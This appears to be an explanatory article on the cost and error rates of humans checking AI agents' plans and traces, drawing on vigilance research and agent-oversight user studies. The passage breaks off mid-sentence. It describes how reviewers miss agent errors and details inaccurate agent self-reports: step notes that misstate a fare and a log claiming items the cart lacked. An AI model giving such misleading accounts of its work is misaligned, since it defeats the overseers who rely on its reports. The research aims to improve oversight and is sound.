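# Human review of multi-step AI agent work: its cost, its errors and the case for automated flagging

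## What it takes to check an agent's work

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Usually, a large language model reads the current situation, chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how the model has to keep updating its beliefs and plans as it works. A step is one action together with its reasoning and result. Booking a restaurant might take ten steps, while a programming job can take hundreds.

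Agents make mistakes, some of which spend money or delete files, so users often want a human reviewer to check the steps. The reviewer can work from two documents, a plan and a trace. Many agents write a plan, which lists the steps they propose, before they act. The software around the agent keeps the trace, which records the agent's steps, its stated reasons, the results its tools returned and, for work in a browser, screenshots.

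A person can check an agent's work before, during or after the run. Before the run, the reviewer can read only the plan. It is short and easy to correct because the agent hasn't acted yet, but reading it won't reveal problems that emerge only during the run, such as a full train. During the run, the reviewer can watch each step or answer approval prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. People who answer many prompts, nearly all of them harmless, gradually give them less attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. After the run, the reviewer can examine the whole trace and the outcome, but the agent may already have spent money.

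Software can do part of the checking at any of these points. An automated checker flags suspect steps or escalates, which means it passes the decision to a person. How much this helps depends on what the person would otherwise have to do.

### One step of a trip

In an invented example, a manager in Leeds asks an agent to book a trip to Edinburgh for a meeting at 2 p.m. on Thursday. She wants to arrive by noon on a refundable return train ticket costing no more than £150, and to stay in a hotel within walking distance of the meeting. The task takes the agent 25 steps. The trace for step 14 contains a record of one click, a screenshot of the shopping basket, and a note that the agent has chosen the 08:05 train with a refundable fare at £96. A reviewer has to decide from this whether step 14 is right.

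To judge step 14, the manager has to recall the whole goal, including the condition about noon that she typed twenty minutes ago and that doesn't appear on this screen. She also has to work out what the earlier steps did. The basket shows a time and a price, but not the date the agent set at step 5. If that date is wrong, the agent has chosen a sensible train on the wrong day. The basket also doesn't show that at step 9 the agent ticked a box for a railcard she doesn't own, which is why the fare looks so good.

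A language model wrote the note, which may not match the click. The note includes the word "refundable", but the fare in the screenshot is labelled "Advance", a cheap type of ticket that British train companies do not normally refund. A reviewer who reads the notes and skips the screenshots will find the account coherent and miss the discrepancy.

Omissions are even harder to spot. The agent never looked up how far the hotel is from the meeting, but the trace doesn't record omissions, so the manager will notice this one only if she checks the trace against her own list of what should have happened. The run ends with a confirmation page and a booking number, as it would have if everything had gone well. This is a silent defect, an error that produces no visible failure and that only deliberate checking reveals.

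All this depends on working memory, which holds the few items a person is using at the moment. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* explains that researchers who study sustained attention distinguish simultaneous tasks, in which the observer sees the item being judged and the standard side by side, from successive tasks, in which the observer has to remember the standard. Comparing step 14 with step 5 is a successive task unless the manager scrolls back or the software shows the two together.

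Rebuilding the state also takes time. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They kept in mind the predictions and decisions they had drawn from the readings, rather than the raw readings themselves. A reviewer who opens a trace in the middle starts without that preparation.

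### Fifty steps

Suppose that each step of a run has a 98% chance of being right and that errors occur independently. The chance that all steps of a 50-step run are right is then 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, so about 64% of such runs contain at least one error. But a reviewer reads individual steps, and only 2% of those are faulty, on average one per run. This share of faulty steps is the base rate of faults.

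A more accurate agent makes fewer errors, but a reviewer has to read more steps to find each one. With a step accuracy of 0.999, only about 5% of 50-step runs go wrong, but the reviewer reads about a thousand steps for every error. More accurate agents can also complete longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives how long a task a model can finish, also assuming that accuracy is constant and independent across steps. It shows that once step accuracy is high, a small gain in accuracy greatly increases that length. A model has an even chance of getting through about 34 steps without error at an accuracy of 0.98, about 69 at 0.99 and nearly 700 at 0.999. If the better agent is given longer tasks, the reviewer has to check longer traces with sparser errors.

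The assumption that errors are independent is convenient but probably false. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model that nobody has confirmed as a law. It cites work that found failures clustered at a particular stage of the run, and work on coding agents that found measurable strain in the trace before the failure. The survey suggests that runs tend to either go fine or derail catastrophically, and that the field cannot yet reliably predict which. If that is right, 64% is too high an estimate of the share of runs with an error at a 2% error rate, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer runs.

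*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* describes an agent in a physical setting that reliably moves one coloured cube but fails completely once the task needs three steps in a row. Multiplying the steps' success rates cannot explain this, because three reliable steps should still be fairly reliable together.

Long runs can succeed, however. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports completing a million-step task without errors by splitting it into the smallest possible pieces, so that an agent could attend to one at a time. Even there, errors do not look independent, since the paper treats a badly formatted answer as a hint that the reasoning behind it may also be wrong.

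For the manager in Leeds, a wrong date at step 5 spoils the twenty steps after it, though each of those steps looks reasonable next to the ones around it.

### Hits, misses and the threshold

Signal detection theory has standard terms for the results of a reviewer's search for faulty steps. Objecting to a faulty step is a hit, and letting one through is a miss. Objecting to a sound step is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of faulty steps the reviewer lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound steps she objects to, which engineers call the false-positive rate when software does the judging.

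The theory splits her performance into sensitivity, which is how well she can tell faulty steps from sound ones, and a decision threshold, or criterion, which is how much suspicion it takes before she objects. In a hypothetical example, she reads 1,000 steps, 20 of them faulty. Her suspicion averages 0 for sound steps and 2 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 2.

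| Threshold | Faults caught (of 20) | Faults missed | Sound steps she objects to (of 980) | Mistakes in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 3 | 155 | 158 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| 3 | 3 | 17 | 1 | 18 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling faulty steps from sound ones in every row. With a threshold of 3 she makes the fewest mistakes overall, even though she misses 17 of the 20 faults. If half the steps were faulty, a threshold of 1 would give the fewest mistakes. So a reviewer who hears a complaint about every needless objection, but nothing about the faults she misses, has a decent reason to gradually raise her threshold.

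A reviewer can miss an error because she cannot tell that something is wrong or because she has stopped looking. She may be unable to tell because the fare conditions are missing from the screenshot, or because she doesn't know what "Advance" means on a ticket. In other cases the wrong date is clearly visible, but after a run of good steps she no longer reads dates. This inattention can be partial, when her threshold for flagging an error has risen and she half notices the problem but lets it go, or complete, when her mind wanders. Putting more information on the screen helps only the reviewer who cannot tell, and may make inattention worse by giving her more to read.

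### Rare targets

When the fault rate is 2% or less, a reviewer is in the position of an airport screener, looking for something that is rarely there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. WBUR (2011), describing Wolfe's laboratory work, reported that if 20 X-rays of bags with guns and knives are put into a stack of 40, a typical searcher misses about four of them. If the same 20 are put into a stack of 1,000, the searcher misses eight or nine.

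This is the low-prevalence effect, and it seems to get worse as targets get rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found items that turned up more than 1% of the time on 92% of occasions, but found those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time on only 27%. The 92% figure is much better than Wolfe's for similar rarity, so the exact numbers depend on the task. Training does not protect much against the effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls stubborn and reports in radiologists and airport security officers too.

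*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers demanded more evidence before reporting one. This shift was very large, averaging 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The table above illustrates this pattern. The size of the shift is somewhat uncertain because smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which may point to publication bias, and the analysis could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified.

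They also found that the shift was larger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, and they suggest that laboratory studies may therefore overstate the effect for workplaces where such feedback is scarce. People who review agents' work often get little feedback. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time without feedback, the reverse happens: as one category becomes scarce, people widen their idea of what belongs in it. Judging steps one by one resembles sorting at least as much as it resembles searching a suitcase for a knife, so a reviewer without feedback might object too often. The search studies don't establish whether she would object too often or too rarely.

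People may miss rare things largely because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed 60 people who looked for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials. The T appeared on 10% of trials for some people and 50% for the rest. After a quarter of the trials, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the statistical comparisons mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. The team reasonably doesn't attribute the whole effect to mind wandering, since some of the model comparisons were close and two decades of earlier work point to a direct effect of rarity as well.

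For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes missed rare targets to how much evidence people need before they respond to an item, rather than to ending the search too early. Under either explanation, most misses involve targets that people could have seen.

### Time on watch

A reviewer who watches an agent live also faces a problem that British radar crews had during the Second World War. Airborne observers looking for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more blips on their screens the longer they flew, although they were well trained and had good reason to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built the "Clock Test", a simulated radar display. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* describes how people spent two hours watching a clock that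 moved forward one second at a time, and pressed a button whenever it jumped two seconds, which happened about twelve times in half an hour.

The accuracy of Mackworth's participants fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Later experiments found that at least half of the loss occurred within the first 15 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes the remedies Mackworth tried. A telephone call, a half-hour break or news of how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a company that responds to missed errors by reminding reviewers to be careful may see no improvement.

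*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argued that watchers fail because watching is hard work that uses up their attention. Researchers had long supposed that the job was too easy and watchers dozed off. But watchers report a high workload, and over a session their distress rises and their engagement falls. Blood flow in the brain, measured by ultrasound, also changes as their performance declines.

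Researchers still disagree about what declines during a watch. Of two experiments published in 1963, one found that the threshold for reporting a signal rises and the other that sensitivity falls. False alarms can in principle settle the question, because a higher threshold reduces both hits and false alarms, while lower sensitivity reduces only hits. But watchers in these experiments make so few false alarms that there is often no room for a drop, and *The vigilance decrement* concludes that a raised threshold or a spell of inattention can then be mistaken for lost sensitivity. A 2021 study found evidence for all three. When other researchers applied its method to a larger dataset, they found lapses of attention instead of a loss of sensitivity. Recent evidence therefore leans towards inattention, though the review does not rule out real losses of sensitivity in some situations.

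It is unclear how far these findings apply to someone reading a trace at a desk. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* raises the same doubt about office work in general, since many laboratory tasks are boring and undemanding. Unlike Mackworth's watchers, a trace reader sets her own pace and can go back. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that experiments with complicated displays, showing 6 to 36 sources at once, found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. The half-hour figure therefore applies better to live monitoring of a mostly uneventful run than to reading a trace, where the rarity of faults is probably the bigger problem.

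### Trusting the machine

Unlike the clock and the X-ray image, an agent's work comes with the agent's own assessment of it. Its note at step 14 amounts to an assurance that the step is fine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, which discusses doctors who use decision software, reports that this tendency is apparently strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. Automation complacency is the related tendency to check a system less because it usually works. People are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both tendencies to where people direct their attention and found them in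 experts as well as beginners.

Bainbridge had seen the outline of the problem in 1983. Designers automate a plant because they think the operator unreliable, and then leave the operator whatever they could not automate, including the job of watching the automation. Nobody can watch for rare abnormalities for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. (Their own skill at the task also fades while the machine does it.)

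Bainbridge also argued that the operator has an impossible task, because they cannot check the computer's decisions in real time. The plant uses a computer because the computer takes more into account and decides better or faster than the operator. The operator can therefore judge only at some general level whether its decisions seem acceptable.

For agents, that is too strong when the task is simple. A trace lets the reviewer take her time, and the manager in Leeds can see that a ticket is for Wednesday without being good at booking trains. It is about right for a long program or a piece of specialist analysis, where the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the work is correct however hard she looks.

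Checking also takes effort that the automation was supposed to save. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a system performed worse with computer aid because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. She argues that if people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even when that is not the most efficient approach.

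She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because she worried that a controller that keeps compensating for a fault hides it until it can no longer be controlled. An agent that meets a broken booking page may try another site, accept a different fare and still send the manager a confirmation number, so she may not notice that anything went wrong.

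## Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

If the manager in Leeds saw a wrong date in the agent's plan, she could retype it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research system that allows this kind of editing, which they call co-planning. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and nothing runs until the user accepts it. They argue that, because a run can last from minutes to hours, clearing up a misunderstanding beforehand takes much less effort than repairing the result. The user may also know something the agent doesn't. For example, an agent asked to buy a Surface laptop charger might sensibly plan to search Amazon, but a user who knows that Microsoft officially sells it only on its own site can change that step.

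Plans are also short. On three of the four sets of test tasks Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps and the longest had nine.

A well-informed reviewer could in principle improve an agent's results a lot. Mozannar and colleagues had a second language model play the user and gave it a human-written solution plan for each task. The share of tasks completed rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. But this simulated user could also help during the run, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from planning. Real reviewers also don't have a correct plan to consult.

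### Editing and supervising a daily assistant

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what people do with plans when they haven't been given the answer. The study analysed data from 248 people, recruited online, who used an assistant built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated everyday tasks. For each task, the assistant had a plan of numbered main steps with details beneath, and it turned each main step into one action, such as a payment. Three of the six plans had a flaw.

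Each of the four groups had 60 to 64 people. One group could change nothing. The second could supervise the run by approving, correcting or replacing each action. The third could edit the plan, and the fourth could do both. The table gives the share of runs that ended with the correct result.

| Task | Starting plan | No involvement | Supervise run | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
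| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages do not differ reliably. People who did both came out slightly ahead, and people who only edited the plan did worst.

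He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They called the answer calibrated if the person trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Averaged over the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, people trusted both correct and flawed plans about 87% of the time, so their sensitivity, in signal detection terms, was roughly zero. Being able to edit made no reliable difference on the flawed plans, where between 7% and 27% of answers were calibrated.

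That comparison is rough, because the flawed and correct plans belonged to different tasks. The scoring is also somewhat harsh, since it counts trust in the credit card plan as a mistake even though most runs of that plan succeeded. The currency plan is the clearest case, because it failed every time in the groups that couldn't edit it, and 80% to 89% of the participants in those groups trusted it.

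People in a pilot study had rated the three tasks with flawed plans as the riskier ones, so low stakes don't seem to explain this result. But the money was imaginary, and the bonus for a good plan or a correct result was five pence. People spending their own money might read the plans more carefully.

### What editing fixed and what it broke

Editing clearly helped only with the currency plan. The user wanted to buy euros and then sell some dollars, and the plan put both transactions under one main step. Because the assistant performed only one action per main step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. People could fix this by splitting the step, but few ended up with a correct result. The flaw is odd because it breaks a rule of the interface, which people had learned in a tutorial a few minutes earlier, so someone who understood currency exchange could still miss it.

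The alarm plan was correct, and editing made it worse. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, with Thursday's moved to 8:00 in the evening. The plan scored 5 out of 5 for quality before editing, and averaged 4.3 and 4.8 in the two groups that could edit it. Accuracy fell from 95% to 75% without supervision, and from 89% to 82% with it. One possible reason is that the plan's first heading is "Set the alarm for every day", while the details beneath it specify Monday to Friday, so a careful editor might have changed the details to match the heading.

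Editing also lowered the quality of the other two correct plans and of the TV repair plan. Editing can only make a perfect plan worse, so whether it helps overall depends on how many plans are flawed. Half of these plans were flawed, which should have favoured the editors, but average plan quality still fell slightly. An agent that plans better would produce fewer plans that need editing.

People who could edit the plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans. One called planning challenging and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

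### A payment with a step missing

The credit card plan shows why a flawed plan can look fine. The user asks for the current debt on a credit card ending in 12345, a payment of $12,000 towards it from a savings card, and the bills due in the next 30 days. In shortened form, the plan is:

1. Inquire about the debt. Obtain the credit card information (last five digits 12345), log in, look up the debt and confirm the amount.
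2. Repay the debt. Obtain the savings card number, transfer the money and confirm the transfer.
3. Check future bills. Set the date range, look up the outstanding amount and confirm it.

The plan needs another main step, a search for the full number of the card that ends in 12345. Without this step, the assistant enters "12345" as the card number in all three actions. He and colleagues write that the assistant cannot do the task correctly this way, though their simulation evidently accepted many of the runs.

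A reader who checks each line of the plan against the request will find no fault in any line. The numbering doesn't show that a step is missing, so, as with an omission in a trace, she can find it only by making her own list of what the job requires. That means doing much of the planning she had delegated. She also has to know that the payment tool needs a full card number. Participants could click a button to read descriptions of the tools, but they had little reason to do so unless they already suspected a problem. The plan's first line makes the omission harder to notice, because "obtain the credit card information" sounds like the missing step.

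The wrong parameter is hard to spot for a similar reason. The user typed "12345", so a reviewer who checks the plan against the request will find that the two match. A wrong date or amount also looks like a correct one, and the reviewer can catch it only if she knows the right value.

Other problems depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Step 2 pays $12,000 whatever the debt turns out to be, so if step 1 returns $9,000, the payment is too large. To foresee this, the reader has to imagine a result for step 1 and notice that step 2 doesn't check the payment against it. She would have to do the same for every step with an uncertain result. In a study of Magentic-UI with 12 users, the agent looked up ticket prices for the Seattle Aquarium and assumed that the user didn't live in Washington state. A plan to "look up the prices" gives a reader little reason to think about residency.

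### Helping people notice what is missing

A reviewer might do better with a specific question to answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people and five writing tasks. GPT-4o had written the plans and matching drafts in advance. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a set of irrelevant steps, or a missing essential step in a plan for tidying up council minutes. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to state the assumptions behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and imagine it changing or failing. A third group did both and a fourth did neither.

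Asking about assumptions seems well suited to finding omissions, since a missing step often results from an unstated assumption. In separate interviews, one person who answered the question realised that the agent had assumed access to information that wasn't in the source material.

The experiment is hard to interpret because its raw and adjusted results conflict. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the best at reducing overreliance, meaning acceptance of faulty work. In the raw results, the people who answered it were the most accurate, but they were reliably better only than the what-if group, not than the people who got no question. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, they were the least accurate, at 33%, compared with 52% for no question and 58% for the what-if question. The ranking of all four groups is exactly reversed. Tasks with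 errors were also harder to judge in the raw results but easier after adjustment. One of the two analyses seems to have coded right and wrong answers backwards, and until somebody settles which, the experiment can't show that either question helps.

It also differs from a review before the run because people saw the finished draft along with the plan. Of the 12 people interviewed, four read the plan first, five went straight to the draft and three used the plan mainly for reference.

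Drawing the links between steps can also expose an omission. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compares a chat record of a completed run with a workflow view. In one task the agent read the existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out old ones before it updated a spreadsheet. This was hard to see in the final output, but the workflow view showed that the link between the two steps was missing. The same kind of drawing might help with a plan if the plan specifies what each step takes from earlier ones.

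The instructions reviewers get also matter. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants edit an agent's plan without AI help, and their instructions suggest adding missing steps. Someone who is shown a plan with an "Accept" button usually gets no such suggestion.

### Plans that stay open

Some facts missing at the start turn up during the run, so it makes sense to let people change the plan then. One of He and colleagues' participants wanted to plan, test, observe and return to planning. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for researchers that works this way. The plan sits in the researcher's document, and she can assign each step to herself or to the agent. She can run one step, correct its output and then change the steps that follow. If an edit makes the later steps incoherent, the system proposes new ones.

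In a lab study, 16 researchers used Cocoa on open questions from their own projects. Their plans had 86 completed steps, and they edited about a third of these. They added 12 steps and deleted 4. By contrast, participants in He and colleagues' experiment used the delete button 394 times and the add button 183 times. The interfaces and tasks were very different, but people may also notice missing steps more easily when the question is their own.

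The researchers who used Cocoa found it easier to steer than a chat window connected to the same agent, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3. They didn't find it reliably easier to use or more useful. Some ran one step at a time to catch mistakes before later steps built on them. Feng and colleagues measured how people worked and how they rated the system, but not how many errors they caught.

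Magentic-UI is closer to a single approval: the user accepts the whole plan and the agent starts work, though the user can interrupt and the agent can propose a new plan if it gets stuck. Most of the 12 people in its user study edited plans, usually to add personal preferences. Five complained that the plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step. This suggests that co-planning is better for helping users express their preferences than for helping them find the agent's mistakes. Stating a preference is easier than finding a mistake because the user already knows the preference.

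### An approved plan can still go wrong

Even a plan with the top quality score can lead to a wrong result. This happened in about a third of the 717 such cases that He and colleagues examined. In roughly half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail of it wrong, and in nearly all the rest it failed to produce a valid action.

The trip to Japan is the clearest example. The plan was correct and included asking the user to choose between itineraries. In the automatic runs, the assistant chose the first itinerary itself, although only the second met the request. Approving the plan could not have prevented this error, and although supervising the run could have, only about 23% of the people who supervised got the right result.

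The agents in these studies are now old. He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already dated when they published in 2025. Cocoa ran on GPT-4o in late 2024, and Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI in spring 2025 with GPT-4o and o4-mini. Agents in late 2026 are far more capable and probably take invalid actions much less often. There is less reason to think that people have become better at finding faults in a plausible plan. If flawed plans are now rarer, the low-prevalence effect could even make reviewers more likely to miss them.

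It is also uncertain how much an approved plan controls what an agent does. *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that two of the models tested, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, performed only slightly worse when researchers removed the standard plan from a coding agent's instructions, because they already tended to work in a similar way. An agent that appears to follow a plan may therefore be doing what it would have done anyway. An edit that goes against the agent's habits is a harder test, and three of the 12 Magentic-UI users were disappointed that the agent hadn't taken up their changes. A reviewer needs the trace to check whether the agent followed an edit. Some errors are also visible only in the trace, as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) illustrates.

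## Reading the record of a web-browsing agent

A reviewer with the trace can check what the agent did instead of imagining how a plan might go wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reports three studies of how well people check a trace, with 12 participants in each. The agent was Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research system with the editable plans. All six researchers had worked on it, which makes their mostly unflattering results easier to believe.

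Magentic-UI's screen has two halves. One shows the task, the plan and, under each plan step, a description of every action the agent took. When the agent finishes a step, the software collapses these descriptions into a short summary that the reader can expand. The final answer appears at the end. The other half shows the browser, live during the run and afterwards as a series of screenshots. Icons beside some actions open the matching screenshot. A reviewer can stop at the final answer, skim the summaries, or compare the actions one by one with the screenshots.

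### Pizza, recipes and aquarium tickets

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant order, collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. (These seem to be the same 12 people whose plan edits Mozannar and colleagues described, since the two papers share quotations, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.)

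Participants could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together failed in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium ticket task. The researchers chose tasks on which the agent sometimes makes mistakes, so these are not everyday failure rates. But in each failure, a person who could have stepped in either didn't try to fix the error or couldn't fix it.

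In the pizza failure, the participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. With the recipes, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible on the screen.

The aquarium question was about a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old who would visit four times a year. The saving is the cost of the daily tickets minus the cost of the passes. If the two-year-old gets in free, the family needs 12 daily tickets, eight for the adults and four for the older child. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one and carried on. An estimate that is $5 too low makes the saving $20 too small, but the result is still believable. Only three of the six people noticed the estimate, and none of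 the three got the correct answer.

The agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington state could matter more, because it affects all 12 tickets. If residents got a discount of, say, $5 a ticket, the answer would be off by $60. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, which the agent failed to supply. Ticket prices also varied by day. Of the three people who noticed this, one wanted the agent to use the average price, one the highest price, and one only weekend prices.

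The researchers graded all this leniently. They accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so the residency assumption alone didn't count as a failure.

Participants' checking habits help explain the result. Four people concentrated on the final answer rather than the trace, and another four checked further only if something in the output looked wrong. People with either habit would probably miss an estimated ticket price. Three people had doubts about how the agent was working but didn't follow them up. One of them said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website.

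Most participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, so they depend more on the trace. But nine of the 12 found parts of the text, screenshots or plans wordy or repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the moment. Run length might be a simpler cue for deciding which runs deserve a closer look. On a separate set of web tasks, Mozannar and colleagues found that the median successful run took 114 seconds and the median failed run took 237 seconds. Failed runs probably took longer because the agent kept trying different approaches.

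### Three shorter displays

To shorten the trace, the researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand and tested them on 12 employees, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. Participants imagined that they had set a task earlier and were returning to a finished run. They could say that the answer was correct, that it was incorrect, or that there wasn't enough information to tell. The full trace stayed available beside each summary.

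The Flowchart display shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A frame surrounds any group of actions that the agent repeated, such as looking up reviews for each of six hikes. Clicking a box opens a screenshot with the relevant part highlighted.

The Citation display shows a short written justification of the answer and a brief account of the process. Names and actions in the text are underlined, and clicking them brings up the screenshots.

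The Specification display has a checklist of requirements that the answer must meet, each ticked or unticked. For a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement would be that the agent filtered the search to Friday. Below the checklist is a list of assumptions, which are choices that affect the answer but are hard to foresee, such as pricing a museum membership without guests. The display mostly leaves out the order of events.

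| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers | Average time overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 s | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s | 525 s |

People did best with Specification, but the comparison is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display also had its own three tasks, so a display could look good because its tasks were easy. One of the wrong answers in the Specification set was that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park in Manhattan offers classes before 7 a.m., which many people would doubt without any display. The scoring also differed, because "Not enough information" counted as correct for both wrong answers in the Citation set but for only one of the two in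 each of the other sets.

People also spent the most time with Specification, and they may have caught more errors because they looked for longer. Before each task, they estimated how long it would take them by hand, and these estimates averaged between seven and eight minutes. Checking the agent's answer took six and a half minutes with Flowchart or Citation and nearly nine with Specification. The comparison is rough because thinking aloud and writing down their reasons slowed the checking, and the longest estimate they could choose was "10+". Still, for tasks of this size, careful checking may save little or no time over doing the work by hand.

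### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing to the agent's process. One wrote that the steps "seem logical", and another wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

This is poor evidence because an agent can carry out a sensible process badly. Suppose an agent has to open a staff directory, read each profile and compare the dates. If it misreads one profile, its flowchart looks the same as that of an agent that read them all correctly, so the reviewer can't see the error from the flowchart.

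A reasonable process should raise a reviewer's confidence in an answer only if it is more common in runs that end in a right answer than in runs that don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that the process looks reasonable in 95% of successful runs and 85% of failed ones. A reviewer who gives the answer a 50% chance of being right should raise that to only about 53% after seeing a reasonable process. An unreasonable process should lower her estimate to 25%, a much larger change.

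Participants did find errors this way. One saw from the sequence of decisions that the agent had never checked whether the people who reviewed a hike had children, though the task required this check. Reading the process is therefore worthwhile for spotting signs of trouble, but finding none is only weak evidence that the work is correct.

The presence of evidence also persuaded people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". When a claim had more than one screenshot, several participants didn't open them all. This differs a little from automation bias because these reviewers did look at evidence, though mainly evidence the agent had selected.

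The researchers built the displays to follow the agent's account even when it was false. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the Specification display showed a tick beside it. This is realistic, since software that summarises a trace may have no other information, but a reviewer who trusts the ticks will repeat the agent's mistakes.

### A checklist linked to the trace

For the third study, the researchers combined the parts that had worked best. The new interface kept the full trace and added the requirements and assumptions from Specification, along with a short summary in the Citation style. Each requirement now had a green tick if it was met, a red cross if something contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if the agent hadn't found out whether it was met. Clicking an item scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted both. Reviewers could also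 open the website itself.

The comparison was fairer this time. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new interface and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Two answers in each set were right and two were wrong. In one wrong answer, the agent calculated a saving of $195 on passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art when the correct figure was $265. The researchers balanced which display came first and which tasks appeared in each. Participants had about five minutes per task, could use a browser freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

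People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the ordinary display and 230 with the new one. The researchers report this difference as a Hedges' g of −0.65, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual times, adjusted slightly for small samples. The times varied by roughly 62 seconds around their averages, so the 41-second saving is about two thirds of that spread. If the times followed a bell curve, the average person with the new display would be faster than about 74% of people with the ordinary one. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

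The 95% confidence interval for the time saving runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the study can't rule out that there was no saving. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), or from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37.

Even this small gain didn't come from finding errors. The number of judgements of each kind follows from the averages and spreads that the researchers published:

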